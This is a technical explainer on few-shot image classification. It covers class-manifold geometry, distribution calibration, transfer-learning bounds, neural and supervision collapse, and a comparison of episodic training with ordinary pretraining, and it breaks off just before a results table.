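In the Gaussian example, increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 cut one-shot accuracy from 85% to 56%, but in the table above, a higher dimension reduces the error. The results differ because each new feature in the Gaussian example adds noise, while the total amount of variation in the table is fixed.

Each feature in the Gaussian example has noise of variance 1, so *R*² equals the number of features. The squared distance between the centers is always 16, so the signal is 1.6 with 10 features and 0.016 with 1,000. When noise in the prototypes dominates, the SNR is roughly ½*s*√(*DK*). Multiplying the number of features by 100 makes √*D* ten times larger but the signal 100 times smaller, so the SNR falls by a factor of about ten. The extra features hurt here because each adds its own variation, but extra dimensions help when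 they spread the same total variation over more directions. A useful backbone therefore has to reduce the variation within each class relative to the distance between classes, and it does better still if the remaining variation covers many directions.

The formula overestimates accuracy in the Gaussian example because it leaves out several terms. For 1,000 features and one example per class, it gives about 60%, compared with 56% from the full calculation. One of the missing terms Kishida lists is the noise-noise overlap, which is large when both classes vary in the same directions and shrinks as 1/*K*. The others come from random variation in the bias and shrink as 1/*K*². The two classes in the Gaussian example have identical noise, so the omitted terms together are about twice as large as the dimension term.

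If both classes in the first row of the table varied in the same directions, the one-shot error would be nearly 11% instead of 7.5%, and the five-shot error would be 2.8% instead of 2.4%. Kishida reports that Sorscher and colleagues found the noise-noise overlap to be small for real networks, and that the other terms changed the error by less than a few percent with three or more examples. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, kept the noise-noise term when they applied the formula to brain scans.

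Sorscher and colleagues define *R*² as the mean of the squared radii of the ellipsoid that approximates a class. For points on the surface of the ellipsoid, this equals the average squared distance from the center, which is the definition used above. The overlaps must then use the variance along each axis, which is the squared radius divided by the number of axes. In Kishida's simulations, the error kept falling below the predicted minimum when this division was omitted.

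### A test on 1,000 unseen classes

Sorscher and colleagues tested these ideas with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained on the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet training set. The full ImageNet collection has another 20,840 concepts. The researchers excluded broad categories such as "mammal" and abstract ones such as "green", kept the 1,000 remaining concepts with the most images, and took 500 images of each. Every ordered pair of these concepts made a 2-way task, giving 999,000 tasks.

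A prototype classifier on the trained network's 2,048 features averaged 98.6% accuracy with five examples per class and 92.0% with one. With five examples, the same classifier averaged 56% on features from a ResNet-50 with random weights and 66% on raw pixels. The untrained network had the same structure and number of features, used the same support images, and also had a frozen backbone, so the difference between 56% and 98.6% comes from the weights learned on the base classes.

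These figures are much better than the benchmark scores for 5-way tasks, but 2-way tasks are easier. In a 5-way task, a prototype classifier is right only if the example is closer to the true class's prototype than to the other four. If each of the other prototypes is closer 8% of the time, as in the one-shot test, 5-way accuracy could be as low as 68%. With the five-shot error rate, it could be as low as 94.4%.

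The pairs also varied in difficulty. Telling a laughing gull from a black-backed gull is similar to the bird task, but most random pairs are more like telling a laughing gull from a pepperoni pizza. The new concepts were also related to the base classes. For example, the network had been trained on anteaters and badgers, though not on coatis or numbats.

The formula predicted which pairs of classes would be difficult. Sorscher and colleagues measured the four properties for each pair and calculated the SNR. The error predicted from the SNR closely matched the error in the few-shot experiments, even though real classes are not exact ellipsoids.

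The formula also explains why one-shot errors can fall mostly on one class. In one-shot tasks with two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the classifier got 87% of the prairie gentians right but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. A single image of a highly variable class usually lies far from the class center. New images of either class therefore tend to be closer to the prototype of the more uniform class, so the classifier assigns too many images to that class. In the first row of the table, giving class *b* 30% less variance than class *a* would raise the one-shot error on *a* from 7.5% to 14% and lower the error on *b* to about 2%. The effect shrinks as *K* grows, because averaging brings both prototypes closer to their class centers.

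A class name was about as useful as one photograph for recognizing a new concept. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them in text. They found the rotation, shift and rescaling that best matched the vectors for the 1,000 base class names to the centers of those classes in the image network. Applying the same transformation to the names of the new concepts gave prototypes without any images, and classifying with these prototypes was correct 93.4% of the time. The name-based prototypes lay further from the true centers than one-shot prototypes did, but the classes varied less along the line between two name-based prototypes.

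### What changes inside the network

For almost every concept, the last layer of the trained ResNet-50 had a higher signal, a higher dimension and a lower overlap than the raw pixels. In the early layers, the dimension rose steeply and the overlap fell. In the last few layers, the signal rose sharply, while the dimension dropped and the overlap grew slightly.

In the last layer, a typical new class varied over only about 35 effective dimensions out of 2,048 features. A classifier can therefore do well with far fewer features. Sorscher and colleagues show that using *M* randomly chosen features divides the SNR by √(1 + *D*/*M*), where *D* is the effective dimension. With 200 features and a dimension of 35, the SNR is 92% of its value with all the features. In their experiments, 200 features did almost as well as all 2,048.

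The new concepts had nearly the same geometry as the 1,000 base classes. The base classes had a slightly higher signal and slightly lower overlaps, but the first stage of training had not separated them at the expense of other classes. Networks that were better at classifying the base classes were also better at learning the new concepts, with a correlation of 0.92 across network designs.

A network can't easily increase signal and dimension together. St-Yves and colleagues measured both across regions of the human visual cortex and across the layers of image networks, and found that one tended to fall where the other rose. Accuracy improved from early to later visual areas because the class centers moved apart, and across the early and middle layers of the networks because the dimension grew.

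Training on base classes also pushes the features toward low dimension. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) explains that a layer can separate a larger number of familiar classes when each class forms a compact, low-dimensional cloud. The first stage trains the network to separate familiar classes, and in the extreme case the features of each base class shrink almost to a point, a state known as neural collapse. But a higher dimension is better for learning a new class from a few examples, as long as the signal stays the same.

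### Borrowing the spread of similar classes

Even with a good backbone, a few examples show very little about how much a class varies, and one image shows nothing. Fully describing the variation of 640 features takes a covariance matrix with 205,120 distinct entries. The base classes have enough images to estimate variation much better. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that people may learn new concepts this way, by expecting them to vary about as much as familiar ones do.

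Yang, Liu and Xu (2021), in *Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning*, turned this idea into a method called distribution calibration. It relies on similar classes having similar statistics. In their features, the class averages of Arctic fox and white wolf were 97% similar, and so were the variances. For Arctic fox and beer bottle, the figures were 34% and 11%. The method leaves the backbone frozen and works as follows:

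1. For each base class, calculate the average and the covariance matrix of its features.
2. Take the square root of every feature of the support and query images. This reduces the influence of a few very large values and makes the features closer to Gaussian.
3. For each support image, find the two base classes whose averages are nearest.
4. Average those two class averages with the image's own features to get an estimated center for the new class. Average the two covariance matrices and add a small constant to every entry to get an estimated spread.
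5. Draw artificial features from a Gaussian with this center and spread, 750 for each new class.
6. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the real and artificial features together.

With more than one support image per class, the method repeats steps 3 and 4 for each image and divides the 750 draws equally among the resulting Gaussians. The square root has to come first because some features are skewed. Yang and colleagues found that the features of base classes were close to Gaussian, while those of new classes were more skewed, so the backbone represents the two kinds of class differently.

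Yang and colleagues tested the method on miniImageNet with a 28-layer wide ResNet. In the first stage, they also trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed to 5-way accuracy.

| Method | 1 example per class | 5 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the support set alone | 56.37% | 79.03% |
| With the square root | 64.30% | 81.33% |
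| With artificial features | 63.70% | 82.26% |
| With both | 68.57% | 82.88% |

The gain was 12.2 percentage points with one example and 3.9 with five. The gain should shrink in this way if the method supplies information that extra examples would otherwise provide. But the square root alone, which uses no information from the base classes, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.2 points. The artificial features added the other 4.3.

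Simpler ways of borrowing from the base classes did worse. Adding one real feature list from the nearest base class to the support set raised one-shot accuracy to 62.39%, but adding 100 raised it to only 57.33%, because many examples from a different class shift the estimate of the new class toward that class. Leaving the support image out of the estimated center in step 4 lowered accuracy from 68.57% to 59.38%, since the base classes provide information about the new class's likely spread but only the support image shows where the class actually is.

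The method helps most when the base classes include a close relative of the new class. Accuracy rose by 21.3 points for the malamute, a sled dog whose nearest base class was 93% similar, and by 9.8 points for ants, whose nearest base class was only 71% similar. In the bird task, a new species of sparrow would probably gain a lot if the base classes included other sparrows, while a species with no close relatives among them would gain less.

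Later work improved the method only modestly. *Adaptive Distribution Calibration for Few-Shot Learning with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (Guo, Tian and colleagues, 2022) replaced the two nearest classes with a weighted combination of all the base classes. The weights came from optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. This beat the original by about 0.5 to 2.3 points across four datasets and two backbones.

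The comparison also raises doubts about how much calibration adds to a well-built linear classifier. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of 100 classes of small images, the original method scored 73.8% on one-shot tasks with a ResNet-12. Guo and colleagues list 73.9% for the simple linear-head procedure of *Rethinking Few-shot Image Classification* with the same type of backbone. With five examples per class, the simple procedure scored 86.9% and the original method 86.0%. The two backbones came from different training runs, so the differences may not come from the classifiers alone. Still, together with the large effect of the square root, these results suggest that part of the 12-point gain on miniImageNet came from a weak baseline.

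Guo and colleagues also found that for a photograph from the new class "plain", meaning open grassland, the five base classes with the most weight included elephant and bear, probably because wild animals are often photographed on plains. Those classes may be a reasonable source of statistics for a landscape. But their high weights also show that the backbone's features still contain a good deal of information about the background, even though the labels in the first stage depended only on the animal.

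## Why should features learned on some classes work for others?

Training on base classes rewards a network only for telling those classes apart, so the network may lose features that matter only for other classes. The success of frozen backbones on novel classes therefore needs an explanation. All the proven explanations assume some link between the base and novel classes, and most objections concern cases where that link is weak.

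### Learning shared features from many tasks

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyze the two-stage procedure of training a backbone and then fitting only a new head. In their simplest version, the backbone is a linear map and the labels are numbers instead of classes. Each input *x* has *d* raw features. A matrix *B*, the same for every task, reduces them to *k* useful ones, where *k* is much smaller than *d*. Each task *t* has its own list of *k* weights, *w_t*, and its labels follow

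$$y = w_t \cdot (B^\top x) + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2$$

There are *T* source tasks with *n₁* examples each, and one target task with *n₂* examples. In the first stage, the learner finds the *B* and source weights that together best fit all *n₁T* source examples. In the second stage, it freezes *B* and fits only the *k* weights of the target task.

Du and colleagues measure the result by the excess risk, which is how much higher the expected risk is than that of the true *B* and weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk, averaged over possible target tasks, satisfies

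$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{dk}{T n_1}\,\log(\kappa n_1) \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}\left(k + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and *c* measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. If the target photographs vary in a direction where the source photographs hardly do, *c* is small and the first term is large. The number κ is the ratio of the source inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest, and it matters little because it appears inside a logarithm.

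Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound is *dk*/(*n₁T*) + *k*/*n₂*, compared with *d*/*n₂* for fitting the target task alone. Both follow from counting unknowns, because the excess risk in linear regression is roughly the noise variance times the number of unknown weights divided by the number of examples. The learner estimates the *dk* entries of the matrix *B* from *n₁T* source examples, and the *k* weights of the target head from *n₂* target examples. Without source tasks, it has to estimate *d* weights from the same *n₂* examples.

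Suppose there are 1,000 raw features, 10 useful ones, 100 source tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 50 target examples. The first term is 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 and the second is 10/50 = 0.2, so the total error is 0.21 times the noise variance. Without the source tasks, reaching the same error would take about 4,800 target examples. Almost all of the error comes from the target head, so more source data would hardly help.

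These figures assume that the target task does not depend unusually heavily on any one of the 10 useful directions. Without this assumption, the bound for a fixed target task is *k*²*d*/(*n₁T*) + *k*²/*n₁* + *k*/*n₂*, which is 0.31 in the example.

The theorem also requires *n₂* to be well above *k*, so it does not cover a one-shot task unless a couple of features are enough. A second result by Du and colleagues limits the size of the weights instead of requiring *k* to be small. The first stage effectively enlarges the features that were useful on the source tasks. A penalty on large weights in the second stage then makes the head rely mostly on these features, because it can use them with small weights. The part of the error that comes from the target examples then depends on the variance of the inputs along their widest direction instead of their total variance. If the inputs have variance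 1 in each of 1,000 directions, these values are 1 and 1,000. This result is closer to the case of a ResNet-12 with 640 features and five photographs, but it assumes that the target task resembles a random mixture of the source tasks.

### Why the source tasks must be diverse

An earlier bound on the error doesn't shrink as the number of examples per source task grows. According to Du and colleagues, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes proved in 2016 that the error is at most about 1/√*T* + 1/√*n₂* if the source and target tasks are independent draws from the same distribution of tasks, where *T* is the number of source tasks and *n₂* is the number of target examples. With 100 source tasks the first term is 0.1, whether each task has a hundred examples or a million, because even a million photographs of sparrows are only one draw from the distribution of species. Maurer and colleagues also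 gave an example in which this term can't be improved.

Du and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the source tasks are diverse, meaning that the source weights *w₁* to *w_T* cover all *k* directions about equally. Suppose the three useful features of a bird are beak shape, wing pattern and leg color, but no source task uses leg color. The first stage can then fill the third column of *B* with anything, since every choice fits the source examples equally well. A target task that depends on leg color gets no help, however many source examples there are.

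Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turn this idea into a definition that also works for nonlinear backbones and other losses. Take any candidate backbone *h*, and give it the best possible head for each source task. Let *d*_source(*h*) be how much higher its expected loss then is than that of the true backbone, averaged over the source tasks. Let *d*_new(*h*) be the same quantity for the worst new task that the learner might meet. The source tasks are diverse, with constants ν and ε, if every candidate backbone satisfies

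$$d_{\text{new}}(h) \le \frac{d_{\text{source}}(h)}{\nu} + \epsilon$$

If ν is close to 1, a backbone that does well on the source tasks must also do well on new ones. If ν is close to 0, it can do well on the source tasks and fail on a new one. In Du and colleagues' notation, the resulting bound on the excess risk is

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + T\,C(F)}{n_1 T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{n_2}}$$

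where *C(H)* and *C(F)* measure the complexity of the set of possible backbones and the set of possible heads. Because of the square root, a tenfold drop in ν takes a hundred times as many source examples to offset. Diversity therefore matters more than volume once the source data are large. The subject is still active, and *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) takes up task diversity in linear models.

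Du and colleagues note that their results also apply to the usual form of pretraining, which uses one source problem with many classes. The classes, rather than the tasks, must then be diverse. MiniImageNet's 64 base classes can cover at most 64 directions of a ResNet-12's 640-dimensional feature space, so the results give no guarantee for most of that space.

Both papers also assume that some single backbone is good enough for both the source tasks and the target task, which is a large part of what needs explaining. The theorems show how many examples it takes to find shared features if they exist, but not whether, for example, birds and satellite images share any.

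### Treating classes as random draws

Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, instead assume that base and novel classes are independent draws from one large pool of classes. They object that the earlier bounds need enough target examples to fit a head, whereas few-shot learning has only a handful. Their setting has a single source problem with *l* classes and *m* images per class, and a target task with *N* classes and *n* examples per class. The learner uses a prototype classifier on the target task.

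Their explanation relies on neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. They observed it in networks that go on training after they already classify every training image correctly. As the features of each class shrink toward a point, the class averages also spread out until they are all about equally far apart. To measure how far this has gone, Galanti and colleagues use the ratio

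$$V(a,b) = \frac{\text{average squared distance of class } a\text{'s images from their center}}{\text{squared distance between the centers of } a \text{ and } b}$$

This is exactly one divided by the signal in the formula of Sorscher and colleagues, and it is 0 under complete collapse.

The main theorem bounds the average few-shot error on new classes. Up to constants and logarithms, it gives

$$\text{error} \lesssim (N-1)\left[\,\bar V + G\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\right)\right]$$

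where *V̄* is the average ratio over pairs of base classes, measured on the training images. The factor *G* grows with the size of the network's weights, its depth and the size of the inputs. It shrinks as the two closest base-class centers move apart. The two fractions account for two separate leaps. The first is from the training images of a base class to other images of that class, and it becomes safer as *m* grows. The second is from the base classes to new ones, which becomes safer only as *l* grows. This is the same limit that Maurer and colleagues found, since the classes are again random draws.

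For miniImageNet, with *m* = 600 and *l* = 64, the fractions are 0.04 and 0.125 in the one-shot case, so the number of classes is the tighter limit. With five shots, the first fraction rises to 1.02. The bound thus gets worse with more target examples. This makes no practical sense, and Galanti and colleagues think it is an artifact of the proof.

The constants are also very large. For a 5-way 1-shot task, the proof multiplies the average ratio *V̄* by about 3,600, so the bound is below 100% error only if *V̄* is under about 0.0003. Even with the most favorable value of *G*, the term with 1/√*l* falls below 100% only with more than 800 million base classes. Galanti and colleagues call their bounds "typically loose" and present them as a proof of concept. The theorem does show that the error goes to zero as *l* and *m* grow if the base classes collapse and *G* stays under control, even with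 a single example per new class.

Their experiments test the tendency more than the bound. They trained wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 base classes from miniImageNet and three other datasets, then tested them on 5-way tasks with new classes. With more base classes, the ratio on new classes fell and few-shot accuracy rose, but the ratio generally leveled off above 1, which is far from collapse.

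Accuracy can be good even when the ratio is above 1. In the first row of the table for Sorscher and colleagues' formula, the ratio is 1, yet the one-shot error on a 2-way task is only 7.5% because each class varies along 50 dimensions. Galanti and colleagues' main theorem doesn't include dimension, though one variant gives a smaller bound if the features of each class are spread equally in all directions.

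### Does collapse reach new images?

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, doubt that collapse can explain success on new data. They distinguish collapse on the training images from collapse on test images of the same classes. Strong test collapse would mean that every new image lands on the point for its correct class. Their definition requires this for training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to yield the best possible classifier, which is absurd. Weak test collapse requires only that every new image land on one of the points, even if it is the wrong one.

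Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The ratio of within-class to between-class variation usually fell to almost zero on the training images, but this did not happen on the test images. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the features of test images became more tightly grouped, while those of training images became less so.

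They also argue that complete test collapse would be harmful. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, and maps every image to one of two points. A new head for the original ten classes can be right about only one class at each point, so it can't exceed 20% accuracy. In an experiment, they trained a network on a similar two-group problem, saved it at different stages, and fine-tuned each saved version on eight of the original classes. The more collapsed the saved network, the lower its accuracy after fine-tuning. An experiment that grouped handwritten digits into odd and even gave the same result.

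These experiments are far from few-shot learning, since the CIFAR-10 task used 10,000 images for fine-tuning. The design is also the hardest case for Galanti and colleagues' theory, which needs many base classes and independently drawn new classes. Here there are only two base classes, and the new classes are subdivisions of them. Training on an ordinary base set with 64 separate classes much more strongly encourages the network to keep features that distinguish kinds of animals.

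Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. An earlier paper by Galanti and colleagues argued that collapse extends to new images and new classes. Hui and colleagues replied that the paper's experiments did not show collapse as they define it, which requires a fixed number of training images and unlimited training time. The 2022 paper no longer relies on that claim. It shows only that a weaker kind of clustering carries over, in which most images lie nearer to their own class center than to another. Both sides can therefore be right, since clusters of new images can be too loose to count as collapse but still tight enough for a prototype classifier.

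### Supervision collapse

A more direct objection is that the network discards any information that its training labels don't require. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) call this "supervision collapse" in *CrossTransformers*. They trained a prototypical network on 712 ImageNet classes from Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets for few-shot testing. They then took images from ImageNet classes outside the 712 and found each one's nearest neighbors in feature space, among images from both the training classes and the new ones.

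Only 5% of the neighbors came from the same class as the image, and many came from a single wrong base class. The neighbors of one screw included buckeyes, which are tree nuts, and those of a knot included gila monsters and other reptiles. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network had learned image patterns that pull each base class tightly together. When one of these patterns appears in a photograph of something new, the network treats it as strong evidence for that base class, because the network has lost the other features that would have shown the difference.

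The 5% figure overstates the problem for ordinary few-shot tasks, whose support sets contain no base classes. A screw whose features fall among those of buckeyes is still classified correctly if the features of the screws in the support set fall there too and those of the other new classes don't. Accuracy suffers when the features of two new classes overlap, or when images of one new class are scattered across several base classes.

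Doersch and colleagues also report that prototypical networks reach about 50% accuracy on held-out ImageNet classes, where guessing would get roughly 5%. An equivalent classifier trained on those classes reaches about 84%. Its 34-point advantage comes both from having many more images of those classes and from having features suited to them.

They tried two remedies. The first encourages the network to learn differences within a class. In half of the training episodes, every image becomes its own class, and the network matches altered copies of images to the original support images. The table shows a ResNet-34's accuracy with and without these episodes, with training otherwise the same.

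| Test dataset | Class labels only | Half the episodes without class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet classes | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| Traffic signs | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 49.9% | 68.5% |
| Fungi | 42.2% | 40.7% |

The gains were small on photographs similar to the base classes and large on handwritten characters, which look nothing like them. This fits the idea that training with labels discards information that only unfamiliar classes need. Using the same image alterations without treating each image as its own class lowered accuracy on almost every dataset, so augmentation alone does not explain the gains. But the method was sensitive to how the features were normalized at test time, and a different normalization lowered accuracy on birds from 71.7% to 60.9%.

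The second remedy, the CrossTransformer, is a new way of comparing images. A prototypical network averages the features from all positions in an image into one list, while the CrossTransformer keeps a separate list for each position on a 14 × 14 grid. For each position in the query image, it averages the features from similar positions in a class's support images, giving the closest matches the most weight. It then compares the query with this average at each position and adds up the differences. Even if a new bird doesn't resemble any base class as a whole, its beak and feet may resemble parts that the network already represents well.

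Trained on the same labels, the CrossTransformer raised accuracy on held-out ImageNet classes from 51.7% to 61.9%, and on aircraft models from 51.6% to 79.7%. ImageNet puts all commercial airplanes in one class, so training on its labels doesn't reward a network for distinguishing aircraft models. The CrossTransformer used no other labels, so class labels alone don't force a network to discard these differences, and the architecture and method of comparison also matter.

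The CrossTransformer's gain on familiar kinds of images mostly disappears against a stronger baseline. *Rethinking Few-shot Image Classification* simply fits a linear head to a frozen backbone. This method scored 60.1% on the held-out ImageNet classes, close to the CrossTransformer's 61.9%, but on aircraft it scored 63.1%, well below the CrossTransformer's 79.7%. Supervision collapse therefore seems most serious when the new classes are subtypes of a single base class.

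### Separating the base classes better can make features worse

If collapse removes useful information, a training method that separates the base classes more strongly should produce less useful features. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tested this with nine loss functions in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss, then tested them on eight other datasets, either by training a linear head on frozen features or by fine-tuning the whole network. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between any two images, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete collapse.

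The table gives results for five of the losses, with accuracy on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species. Label smoothing makes the targets of cross-entropy slightly less certain, and the score penalty discourages large class scores. The cosine loss compares only the directions of the features and the class weights.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Birdsnap, frozen | Birdsnap, fine-tuned |
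|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 55.4% | 76.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 53.6% | 76.3% |
| Score penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.1% | 76.4% |
| Cosine loss | 77.9% | 0.641 | 45.4% | 75.6% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 21.8% | 75.7% |

Of the nine losses Kornblith and colleagues compared, cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but its frozen features worked best on other datasets. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy with frozen features was −0.93. The cosine loss has a temperature setting that directly controls this separation. When they raised the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while accuracy on Birdsnap fell from 50.3% to 35.5%.

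Fine-tuning removed almost all of these differences. The networks were similar in their early and middle layers and differed mainly in the last few, which fine-tuning changes most.

Two further results show that the damage is specific to new classes. Kornblith and colleagues replaced the ImageNet heads with new ones, trained for the same 1,000 classes on 40,000 images that the networks had not seen, and the features with more separation did better. Slightly more separation than cross-entropy gives also helped on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where 25 of the 37 breeds match ImageNet classes. They conclude that the features overfit to the pretraining classes rather than the pretraining images. Checking accuracy on new photographs of base classes can't detect this kind of overfitting, because that accuracy goes up.

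Kornblith and colleagues' own transfer tests used full datasets, and evidence from few-shot tasks is mixed. They mention one study, by Goldblum and colleagues, in which pushing classes further apart improved few-shot accuracy on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and another, by Liu and colleagues, in which a loss that separated the classes less improved it. The results may conflict because the two groups measured different things. Separating the base classes helps few-shot learning only if the separation carries over to new classes, and training can go past the point where it does. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet, few-shot accuracy peaked at about the time the ratio on new classes was lowest. With further training, that ratio rose slightly and accuracy slipped, which they attribute to overfitting to the base data and classes.

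The formula of Sorscher and colleagues shows why few-shot tasks are especially sensitive to this. In the earlier case, the signal was 1, the dimension was 50 and the one-shot error was 7.5%. If the two new species differ only in leg color, and base training shrinks all variation in leg color to a quarter of its size and leaves everything else alone, the distance between the two centers also shrinks to a quarter. The signal drops to about 0.07, and the one-shot error rises to about 41%. With five examples per class, the error rises from 2.4% to 30%. With unlimited examples, it stays at 1.3%, because leg color still separates the species as well as before and the prototypes no longer contain noise. A learner with plenty of data can therefore still use a feature that the backbone has shrunk, but a learner with one photograph can't distinguish it from the larger variations.

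Kornblith and colleagues' frozen features did worse even with full training sets, so those networks probably lost some information entirely, in addition to shrinking some.

### Overfitting to the labels

In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the part of the usual loss that tends to pull all images of a class together. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet labels with networks pretrained, without labels, to tell each image apart from every other. They then fine-tuned both to locate objects in photographs and to label each pixel of street scenes.

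The unlabeled method did better on one object detection benchmark, PASCAL VOC, with an average precision of 48.5 compared with 46.2 for the labeled method. On the larger COCO benchmark and on street scenes, the labeled method was ahead by only 0.2 points each. On PASCAL VOC, the network trained on labels more often drew its boxes in the wrong place.

To see what the features contained, Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct each image from them. Reconstructions from the method trained without labels covered the whole picture, but those from the network trained on labels lost large areas, probably because its features concentrated on the parts of an object that identify its class. A network that recognizes a bird from its head alone may have features that contain little about the legs.

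They then changed the loss to use labels without pulling classes together. The new loss requires each image to differ from images of other classes, but doesn't require it to be close to images of its own class. This small change to the unlabeled method raised its VOC score from 48.5 to 48.8, its COCO score from 38.7 to 39.4, and the accuracy of a linear head on ImageNet from 67.5% to 68.9%, still far below the 77.3% of ordinary training with labels. The improvements on new tasks are consistent with their explanation, but are too small to show that pulling classes together is the main cause of poor transfer. Zhao and colleagues report that tests on few-shot image recognition were also consistent with the explanation.

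Features learned without labels also depend on the base data. Zhao and colleagues ran the unlabeled method on a collection of celebrity faces as well. After fine-tuning on VOC, this network scored 45.3, not far below the 48.5 of the network trained on ImageNet photographs. But with frozen features and a linear head, it classified only 40.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the ImageNet-trained network. The early and middle layers had learned edges, textures and shapes useful for almost any photograph, while the last layer had specialized in faces. A few-shot learner that freezes the backbone and uses only its final features therefore depends on the most specialized part of the network.

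## Does practising on simulated few-shot tasks beat ordinary pretraining?

Ordinary pretraining never requires a network to solve a few-shot task, whereas episodic training makes every training step a simulated one. The trainer samples an episode from the base classes and updates the weights to reduce the loss on its query images. A network that overfits its support sets therefore has a high training loss. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, argue that episodes make training "more faithful to the test environment" and so improve generalization.

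In comparisons from 2019 onward, ordinary pretraining usually did as well as practising on simulated few-shot tasks, or better, when the backbone was deep, though simulated tasks still help with some kinds of problem.

### Prototypical networks

A prototypical network, or ProtoNet, is a backbone trained so that the prototype classifier works well on top of it. Write *c_k* for the prototype of class *k*. In each episode, the network gives a query image *x*, with features *f*(*x*), a probability for each class:

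$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(f(x),\,c_j)}}$$

Here *d* is the squared distance, and the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose a photograph of a kingfisher is at a squared distance of 1 from the kingfisher prototype and 2, 3, 3 and 4 from the other four prototypes. The correct class gets a probability of 0.59, so the loss is 0.52. If an update to the backbone cuts the squared distance to the kingfisher prototype to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.35. Training therefore directly shrinks the variation within classes relative to the distance between them.

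The head has no trainable weights. Snell and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a linear head whose weights for class *k* are 2*c_k* and whose constant term is −|*c_k*|².

With a four-layer backbone, ProtoNet scored 49.42% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 68.20% with five, compared with about 43.6% and 60.6% for the best earlier episodic methods. Snell and colleagues got higher accuracy on 5-way tests by training on 20-way episodes than by training on 5-way episodes that matched the test. They suggest that harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions.

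### MAML

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, uses episodes to find good starting weights for fine-tuning. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, describe it as two loops. The inner loop starts from the shared weights θ and takes a few gradient steps on the support set of task *b*. With one step of size α, the result is

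$$\theta_b = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{support},b}(\theta)$$

The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights on the query sets of several tasks and changes the starting weights to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_b L_{\text{query},b}(\theta_b)$$

A model with one weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ² and task B has the loss 4.5(θ − 10)², on both support and query examples. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 9, close to the best weight for B. With α = 0.1, one inner step from there reaches 8.1 on task A and 9.9 on task B, for a total loss of about 32.9. MAML settles at θ = 1, and one step from there reaches 0.9 on A and 9.1 on B, for a total loss of about 4.1. Before that step, MAML's total loss is 365, compared with 45 for ordinary training, so weights that are good to adapt from can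 perform poorly before adaptation.

### The 2019 comparison

Early papers underestimated ordinary pretraining. Snell and colleagues reprinted the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor rule on features from an ordinarily pretrained four-layer network, which was 28.86% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 49.79% with five. When Chen and colleagues trained such a network themselves, a nearest-neighbor rule scored 44.18% and 56.68%. One cause was that earlier versions of the baseline were pretrained without data augmentation. With a linear head, leaving out augmentation cut accuracy from 42.11% to 36.35% with one example and from 62.53% to 54.50% with five. With five examples, this baseline trailed ProtoNet by almost 10 points without augmentation and by less than 2 points with it.

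Chen and colleagues then compared methods using the same backbones, augmentation and optimizer. Four of the methods were episodic: ProtoNet, MAML, MatchingNet and RelationNet. MatchingNet, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, weights each support label by how similar its example is to the query, and RelationNet trains a small network to score similarity. The other methods used ordinary pretraining, then trained a new head on the frozen backbone, either a linear head or a cosine head, which compares only the directions of vectors.

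The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy. In the last column, the base classes come from miniImageNet and the novel classes are CUB's birds.

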